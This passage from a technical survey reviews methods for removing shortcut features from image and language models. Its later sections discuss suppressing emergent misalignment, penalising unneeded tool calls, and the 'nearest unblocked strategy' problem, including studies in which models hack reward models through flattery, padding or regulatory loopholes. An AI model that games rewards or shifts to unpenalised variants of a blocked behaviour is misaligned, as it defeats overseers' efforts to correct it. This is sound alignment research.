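The product w · Px is zero for every input, so the old probe now gives every input the same score. Each round removes one dimension, and each new probe's direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so later rounds don't undo earlier ones.

Suppose two numbers describe each bird photograph. The first is 2 for a waterbird and −2 for a landbird, and the second is 3 for a water background and −3 for land. If the probe for the background learns w = (0, 1), the projection sets the second number to 0 and leaves the first unchanged. A waterbird on water, (2, 3), and a waterbird on land, (2, −3), both become (2, 0).

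Ravfogel and colleagues' main test used word vectors, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words associated with men from words associated with women. After 35 rounds of INLP, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. INLP had removed the information that a linear classifier can use, which is all it is designed to remove.

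Ten rounds of removing directions learned from data lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", lowered it only to 80.7%.

They also predicted people's professions from short biographies, using activations from the language model BERT. They removed gender from the activations over 300 rounds, then retrained the final classifier. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicted their profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

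### Removing the concept in one step

*LEACE* (2023) shows that the repetition is unnecessary. It proves that a linear classifier can't lower its loss by using the activations if, and only if, their average is the same for every value of the concept. (This holds for the usual convex losses, such as cross-entropy.) One can therefore skip the probes and make the averages equal directly. The method, also called LEACE, does so with the smallest possible average change to the activations:

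r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the directions in which the rescaled activations vary with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from x. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction for a concept with two values.

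INLP removes far more dimensions than LEACE. To erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's activations, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some linear information behind. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports a similar result for gender in word vectors. One projection based on averages protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it disturbed the other relationships between words less. Most of what INLP removes in its later rounds is therefore probably not part of the concept.

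Activations can carry nonlinear information about a concept even when their average is the same for every class. Suppose an activation is always 0 for land and is equally often 1 and −1 for water. Both averages are 0, but a network with a hidden layer can easily tell the two apart. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove such information by using a neural network as the probe and projecting along its gradients. *LEACE* conjectures that removing all nonlinear information without damaging the rest requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose, since a network could in principle encrypt the concept.

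### Why a probe for the background also finds the bird

In the bird example, the probe used only the background. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a probe can also use the intended feature, even when the concept alone is enough to classify every example correctly.

Training favours a wide margin between the classes, and the examples closest to the boundary determine how wide it can be. Suppose the hardest photographs for a background probe show muddy shores, and the bird matches the background in all of them. Giving the bird some weight moves these photographs further from the boundary, so the probe uses both features.

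Suppose this gives a probe with w = (0.6, 0.8). One round of projection then has the following effect:

| Photograph | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (2, 3) | (−0.16, 0.12) |
| Waterbird on land | (2, −3) | (2.72, −2.04) |
| Landbird on water | (−2, 3) | (−2.72, 2.04) |
| Landbird on land | (−2, −3) | (0.16, −0.12) |

Before the projection, a classifier that used only the first number classified all four photographs correctly. Now it misclassifies waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, the two most common kinds. The background can also still be read from the second number, which is positive for water and negative for land in every row. A second probe would find it, and the second round would remove the only dimension left, turning every photograph into (0, 0).

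Kumar and colleagues tested whether removal spares the intended feature, using language-model classifiers that didn't use the unwanted concept to begin with. A good removal method should have left these classifiers unchanged. In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing whenever the concept correlated with the label. On two tasks with tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

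Stopping INLP when accuracy began to drop would also have left the classifier relying more on the shortcut. In a set of artificial sentences where the concept matched the label 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds. At that point, changing the concept moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP.

Kumar and colleagues kept the classifier fixed in these experiments, and retraining it might have repaired some of the damage. But Ravfogel and colleagues did retrain theirs and had a similar problem when predicting the sentiment of tweets after removing information about the writer's race. Accuracy fell only from 76% to 75% when race and sentiment were unrelated, but from 84% to 67% when one group wrote 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones.

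Some of that loss is desirable, because the classifier could no longer use race to guess the sentiment. But 67% is well below the 76% that the classifier had reached when race didn't help, so INLP probably removed information about sentiment too, even though each probe was trained on tweets with the same sentiment, which should have discouraged it from using sentiment.

LEACE can damage the intended feature too. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and match their backgrounds 95% of the time. Applying the formula to the original numbers sets the second number to zero and subtracts 0.6 times the background from the first. The first number then falls from 2 to 0.2 for a waterbird on water and rises from 2 to 3.8 for a waterbird on land. Its sign still gives the right bird, but in the most common photographs, where bird and background match, it is now so close to zero that a little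 noise could reverse the sign. A classifier that had ignored the background would also give different scores to the same bird on water and on land.

The trouble comes from trying to make the concept unpredictable. If birds match their backgrounds 95% of the time, anyone who can recognise the bird can guess the background with 95% accuracy. A method that continues until nobody can predict the background has to remove the bird as well. A perfect removal would leave the bird intact, so the background would still be predictable with 95% accuracy.

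One remedy is to compare backgrounds only among birds of the same kind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes such a constraint, applied separately within each class. In the example, waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land differ only in the second number, so erasing that difference leaves the bird feature intact. The paper also describes SPLINCE, which makes the averages equal but preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. Both approaches need the task labels, and neither can separate bird from background if the two match in every photograph.

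### Accuracy lost when the removal is clean

Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy even when it does not damage the intended features. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show this for linear models that receive the shortcut as a separate input and are trained on fewer examples than there are features.

Suppose the correct rule is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the intended features, and the shortcut is s = z₁ + 2z₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

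- **Without the shortcut:** the model learns y = 2z₁ and ignores z₂, which never varied in training.
- **With the shortcut:** the model learns y = z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + 2z₂, the correct rule.

Removing the shortcut makes this model worse. But if the shortcut were s = z₁ − 3z₂, a model using it would in effect learn 2z₁ − 3z₂, and removing it would help. The training example is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether removal will help or hurt.

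Khani and Liang also give an example with two shortcuts, in which removing one raises the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. In Alavi's linear model, which assumes unlimited data, the other weights stay the same. With little data, the model uses both correlated shortcuts to fit the examples, so removing one makes it rely more on the other.

The effect was smaller on real photographs. Khani and Liang trained a small network on 1,000 images from CelebA to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. One version also received a label for whether the person was wearing earrings.

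| Person in the photograph | Share of photographs (%) | Accuracy with earrings label (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Only earrings | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Only lipstick | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

Removing the label lowered average accuracy by one point and raised accuracy in the worst group by almost 26 points. Most designers who care about robustness would accept that tradeoff, though accuracy fell 11 points for people wearing both.

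More data also reduces the accuracy lost by removing a feature. Khani and Liang took the model that used the earrings label and had it predict lipstick in 50,000 unlabelled photographs. They then added those predictions to the training data for a second model, which did not use the earrings label. The second model's accuracy was 83.2% on average and 58.7% in the worst group.

### Removed features that return

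Retraining after a removal can let a model recover what it lost. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's activations on the biographies, which reduced the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084 without changing the profession classifier. Refitting that classifier on the erased activations raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction.

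The averages for men and women were still equal, but only across all the biographies together. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a classifier may still be able to predict gender within one profession, such as nursing. The refitted classifier may have used differences between men and women within professions.

A network can also rebuild a feature in a different place. Lo, Cohen and Barez (*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, 2024) trained small language models to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They then disabled the half of the neurons that responded most strongly to place names and retrained the models on the same task. In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, disabling the neurons lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it was back to 0.915.

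Place names had been most prominent in the last layer but were now most prominent two layers earlier. The neurons that took over had often responded to related words before. One neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well.

Relearning is easy in this case because the retraining data included labels for the place names, which taught the model the concept again. Disabling half the neurons also damages much more than one concept. In DistilGPT2, another of the models, disabling random neurons did more harm than disabling the neurons for place names.

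Still, a shortcut-removal loop creates the same conditions if the shortcut predicts the label in the retraining data. MaskTune's digits experiment failed for a similar reason when each round's mask replaced the previous one. Randomising the shortcut in the data avoids this problem because relearning the shortcut no longer lowers the loss. Another option is to keep the shortcut suppressed throughout training, as concept ablation during fine-tuning does.

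### Retraining only the last layer

Removing the shortcut may be unnecessary. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that an ordinary network has often already learned the intended feature but gives it too little weight.

A network trained on Waterbirds in the usual way had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original test images and 93.7% when their backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. For a network trained without any birds on the wrong background, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

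Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), is the last-layer retraining that Li and colleagues tested on UrbanCars:

1. Train a network normally on all the training data.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the activations into a prediction.
3. Collect a small set of examples in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common.
4. Train a new last layer on this set, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore most of the activations.

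They repeated step 4 on ten random balanced sets and averaged the weights. The table compares worst-group accuracy with that of group DRO, which needs shortcut labels for all the training data. The MultiNLI task is to judge how two sentences relate, and the CivilComments task is to detect toxic comments.

| Dataset | Standard training (%) | Last layer retrained (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
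| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Retraining only the last layer did about as well as training the whole network with group labels. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) explain why in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, their standard network had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, and the one trained with group DRO had 90.6%. After they retrained the last layer of both, the accuracies were 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively. Results on the other datasets were similar, so group DRO seems to help mainly by weighting the features better, not by learning better ones.

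This weakens the case for the loop on these benchmarks. If the network has already learned the intended feature, it doesn't need the shortcut suppressed to find it, and some kinds of suppression can make the intended feature harder to learn. Izmailov and colleagues found that hiding a random block of each training image worsened the features a network learned on Waterbirds. They suggest that the block is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background, which leads the network to rely more on the background.

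But the method still requires someone to know the shortcut and find enough examples that contradict it. For MultiNLI, a balanced set drawn from the validation data had 613 examples from each of six groups.

The source of the balanced examples also matters. Reusing training images lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 88.3% to 80.7%, perhaps because the network had already memorised the few blond men among them. When Kirichenko and colleagues left the minority groups out of the first stage and used them only for the last layer, worst-group accuracy was 89.0%.

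### When the intended feature isn't there to reweight

Much of the success on Waterbirds comes from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a network trained only on ImageNet and fitted a last layer on the balanced Waterbirds validation set. It reached 88.2%. A larger network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which includes many of the same bird species as classes, reached 94%, and training it on Waterbirds added only 0.3 points. They conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of whether a method learns better features.

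Without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues' method reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, which has too few training images for a model to learn much about birds from scratch. It still reached 85.0% on CelebA, which has far more images. Alavi's results with and without pretraining follow the same pattern.

The method also works poorly when the shortcut is much simpler than the intended feature and always predicts the label in training. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the label, they could recover little about the vehicle from the network's activations. They recovered about as much from a network trained only on digits, which gave 61.4%. When the digit was misleading in 1% of the training images, they recovered nearly as much as a network trained only on vehicles had learned.

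In other cases, suppression works only partly. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on images with altered textures, to make it rely more on shape. They then tested it on images whose shape and texture pointed to different classes. When the network chose one of those two classes, it chose the shape class 34.0% of the time, up from 21.4% before retraining. Training the whole network on the altered images raised this to 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that on medical data, last-layer retraining could improve performance on the worst group but remained susceptible to shortcuts.

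A network has to learn the intended feature before anyone can reweight it. If it hasn't learned that feature, suppressing the shortcut during training, as the feature sieve does, may still be worthwhile.

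## Suppressing unwanted concepts while training language models

In a language model, the unwanted feature is often a concept or a strategy, such as guessing a person's profession from their gender or padding an answer to get a higher score. Researchers suppress it in the model's activations or penalise the behaviour it leads to, because it has no fixed location in the text and can't be erased like the background of a photograph.

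### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, also worked with short biographies, but in their training data the shortcut was perfect. The biographies were all of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and then edited it:

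1. Break the activations down with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People find these directions much easier to interpret than single neurons.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each direction's contribution were zero, and keep the directions with large effects.
3. Have a person look at text that strongly activates each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
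4. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.
5. Optionally, train the edited classifier further on the same data.

Step 2 produced 67 features. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. The table gives results on a balanced test set of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% means it doesn't rely on gender.

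| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Retraining didn't make the model rely on gender again, even though gender still predicted every label. Refitting after LEACE, by contrast, undid much of the improvement, perhaps because LEACE removes far fewer directions than the 55 that Marks and colleagues removed.

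This result supports the third view. The labels couldn't distinguish profession from gender, so the information had to come from the person who judged the 67 features. That person did at least as well as labelled data would have. When Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to pick the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy, worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%. But they ran only one round, on a very small model with two professions.

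### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Marks and colleagues edited a classifier that had already learned the shortcut. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to stop a model from learning it:

1. Find directions in the model's activations, either with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most.
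2. Have a person or another model judge which directions represent unwanted concepts.
3. Fine-tune the model while projecting those directions out of its activations.
4. Stop projecting, and run the model normally.

During fine-tuning, the layers after the projection receive nothing along the unwanted directions. Strengthening the concept along those directions can't lower the loss, so training is unlikely to do it. The finished model still has the concept and can use it where appropriate.

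The best-known test involves emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from such code about tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using principal components, and about sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B. Both results come from suppressing one fixed set of directions, with no second search for what took their place.

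*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) objects that CAFT requires a sparse autoencoder and human interpretation for every new model, and that its performance on a wider range of models is unknown. Achieving the tenfold reduction didn't require an autoencoder, but someone still had to interpret the directions.

Suppressing a concept during training can also backfire. Drake and Eberstadt identified a direction in Qwen2.5 models that corresponds to a misaligned persona. Keeping fine-tuning orthogonal to this direction reduced misalignment in the cases they tested. But when they fine-tuned on openly bad medical advice and steered the model away from the persona, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. The increase occurred in all three training runs, and steering along random directions had no such effect.

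They suggest that removing the direction helps when the persona is a shortcut for a task such as writing insecure code, but not when it is one part of a broader solution. How the concept is suppressed may matter too. Steering adds a constant vector to the activations, which training can cancel by strengthening the concept. Projection removes whatever lies along the concept's direction, so strengthening the concept along that direction has no effect. An earlier method steers the model *towards* the unwanted trait during training, to remove the pressure to learn it. The medical result is therefore a reason for caution about steering, but not direct evidence that CAFT would fail on the same data.

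### A second round inside the network

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) came closer to running the loop inside a language model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, aiming to teach it to give bad financial advice without making it misaligned on other topics.

They first compared the model before and after ordinary fine-tuning to find features that had changed. They then kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model again with the loss

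L = fine-tuning loss + λ × Σₖ max(0, dₖ)²

Here dₖ is how far feature k has moved from its original value in the direction associated with misalignment, and the penalty is averaged over the words of the training answers. A harmful feature that rises from 2 to 5 at a given word adds 9λ there, while one that falls from 2 to 1 adds nothing.

After one pass through the data with ordinary fine-tuning, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The penalty reduced this to 21% with λ at 1,000 and 2.8% with λ at 100,000, although 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Freezing the layers after the penalised one brought misalignment down to 3% with almost no extra incoherence. Penalising 20 random features instead didn't help. The original 20 also worked for five other narrow tasks, such as bad legal advice, which suggests they weren't specific to finance.

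The misalignment came back when training continued. With λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features were still suppressed and something else had taken over. Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for the replacement in three ways:

- They froze the later layers, and misalignment still returned.
- They replaced the penalised layer's activations with the original model's for each generated word, and misalignment fell to zero. The replacement was therefore already present at that layer.
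- They repeated their search and found 20 features with about 60% of the first set's effect on misalignment.

For the second and final round, they penalised 100 features drawn from both searches. Misalignment then stayed consistently lower during longer training. This improvement may not have come from repeating the process, because the second round also blocked five times as many features as the first. In their other experiments, the number of features mattered much more than which search had found them, so blocking 80 more from the first search might have worked as well.

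The stripes in Alavi's cat and dog images became the replacement feature in much the same way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends stopping training early as a remedy for emergent misalignment, but doing so here would have hidden the replacement.

### Tool calls triggered by a cue

Shortcuts can also affect which actions a model takes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers, each gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for running code. They added a cue to every factual question, such as a line resembling a web index reference. The cue contained no information about whether a search was necessary.

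They then added the cue to maths problems from DeepMath, a set of hard problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and measured how often the model searched.

| Cue used in training | DeepMath, with cue (%) | DeepMath, without cue (%) | GSM8K, with cue (%) | GSM8K, without cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction about answer format | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Web index line | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
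| Reference tag | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |

The habit was strong only when the cue and task nearly always appeared together. For the answer-format cue on DeepMath, searching increased by 11.7 points when 80% of the cued training examples were search questions, and by at most 2.1 points when 70% or fewer were. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact threshold may differ.

The model also had to be learning to use the tool. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on maths barely changed. Cues that suggested programming didn't cause a comparable increase in unnecessary code on the maths problems. Adding the same cues to factual questions raised searching by at most 3.5 points, so the cue's meaning mattered too.

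The remedy subtracts 0.5 from the score for each tool call that another language model labels unnecessary. With this penalty, the cue raised searching on maths problems by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on those problems mostly stayed the same or improved.

Unlike the suppression methods for images, this one leaves the cue in the prompt and scores whether the model had a good reason to act. It worked surprisingly well, given that the cue never appeared on a maths problem in training, so the penalty never applied to the mistake the test measured. The model may have learned to consider whether a question needs a search, or just to search less. Results on factual questions would help distinguish these explanations, but Yang and colleagues report the effect of the penalty only on maths, where never searching is a good policy.

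### The nearest unblocked strategy

Penalising a behaviour may lead a system to the most similar behaviour that isn't penalised, an older worry that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, called the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of a system that maximises human happiness. The system plans to give people heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that, and it then plans to use cocaine. After they forbid every listed drug, it plans to invent a new one. After they forbid it from giving people any drug, it plans to pay humans to give people drugs.

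In round i, the system chooses the plan Xᵢ that maximises a score Uᵢ. The programmers then subtract a penalty Pᵢ that covers Xᵢ, so the new score is Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ. The next plan, Xᵢ₊₁, will probably differ from Xᵢ just enough to avoid the penalty. Suppose heroin scores 100, cocaine 98, an unlisted drug 97 and telling jokes 40. A penalty of 100 on heroin makes cocaine the best plan, and the system tells jokes only after the programmers have penalised every plan that scores above 40.

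The argument has three preconditions:

- The system searches for whatever achieves its goal, so blocking one plan leads it to others that work for the same reason.
- There are too many similar plans for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, one can check every square.
- The system has no complete definition of what people value. A chess program has a complete definition of winning, so its designers don't need an endless series of patches.

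This argument resembles the ranking of cues in image models, where the next cue takes over after each removal. But here the replacement is expected to be similar to what it replaces, which isn't generally true of images (a watermark doesn't look like a lake). The replacement may also take time to appear. In the example, the system behaves well for a while after a patch and misbehaves again when it becomes capable enough to think of new plans. A short experiment in which nothing replaces a penalised behaviour is therefore only weak evidence against the argument.

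A commenter named Paul largely agreed, but thought that designs of the form "maximise X, except for Y" were so clearly hopeless that reasonable people would mostly build something else. Arbital suggests listing permitted strategies instead of forbidden ones. The tool-use penalty partly takes this approach. It covers any unnecessary call, whatever prompted it, so the model couldn't avoid the penalty by switching to another cue, but it requires a judge that can recognise which calls are necessary.

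### Do new reward hacks replace penalised ones?

Reward hacking means getting a higher score without doing the task better. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* studied it in two settings, one prone to flattery in medical chats and the other to invented facts in biographies. Improved monitors reduced reward hacking from 70–100% to 0% across the two settings. But each setting was designed around a single hack, so the results are a poor test of whether a different hack would appear once the first was suppressed.

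Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, ran many more rounds. They trained one model to reply as a counsellor and another to write stories. A reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the answers in both cases. Every five steps, another language model examined 32 answers for flaws in the high-scoring ones and could add one penalty. An answer lost 0.5 points for each penalty it triggered. Training lasted 200 steps, which allowed about 40 rounds, and produced 20 different penalties for counselling and 15 for stories.

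New problems kept appearing until near the end, and several of them look like variations on earlier ones. These five counselling penalties all concern unrequested explanations:

| Step | Penalised behaviour |
|---|---|
| 25 | Padding a simple activity with scientific explanation |
| 57 | Explaining the clinical mechanism behind a suggested exercise |
| 102 | Giving a short lecture on why a symptom matters |
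| 162 | Explaining at length why a technique works |
| 177 | Explaining how a tool works before proposing it |

A separate check was supposed to reject candidates that overlapped with active penalties, so the model may have kept producing versions that their wording didn't cover. Another penalty targeted casual openings such as "Okay, so", and one sample reply from the end of training opens with "Got it."

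However, a later penalty doesn't necessarily target a new behaviour. The procedure could add only one penalty at a time, so some of these habits may have been present before they were penalised. The model trained without penalties had many of them too. At the end of training, its counselling replies triggered more than four of the 20 criteria on average, compared with fewer than two for the penalised model. The penalties therefore didn't just replace some listed habits with others, though they might have shifted the model to unlisted ones.

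External benchmarks provide a check on that. The counselling benchmark runs from 1 to 6 and the writing benchmark from 0 to 100.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Writing, best | Writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties clearly helped, and two other judges gave similar results for counselling. Scores still ended slightly below their best, but we would expect some of that drop because the best score was picked from many noisy measurements.

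Old behaviours could also return. The procedure dropped a penalty once no sampled answer triggered it. In the story task, it added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and had to add it again at step 45.

Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs of counselling replies to about 30,000 original training examples. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and the other triggered at least one. A new model trained on the corrected reward again improved on the benchmark at first, then got worse while its reward kept rising. Most of the penalties found in that run were different from the original ones. In a separate experiment with longer conversations and the original reward model, some of the same penalties reappeared. These results suggest that the correction removed some of the old hacks and that others emerged during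 training, but a repeat run with the uncorrected reward would be needed to show how much the list of penalties varies by chance.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find high-scoring plans in 72 simulated settings with written rules, such as financial regulations. After every training iteration, they added rules against the loopholes the model had exploited, and plans that broke those rules earned nothing. In settings based on real regulations, the model found 61% of the loopholes that regulators had since closed. A model that received the same growing list of rules but no further training found 43%.

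Liu and colleagues report that the process didn't settle down and that new patches led to subtler loopholes. This fits the nearest unblocked strategy problem well, but their scoring encouraged this result. A permitted plan earned an extra half point for beating the best score so far, which directly rewarded the model for continuing to find higher-scoring plans. Every setting also contained loopholes by design, and an honest plan that scored less than the remaining loopholes could not win.
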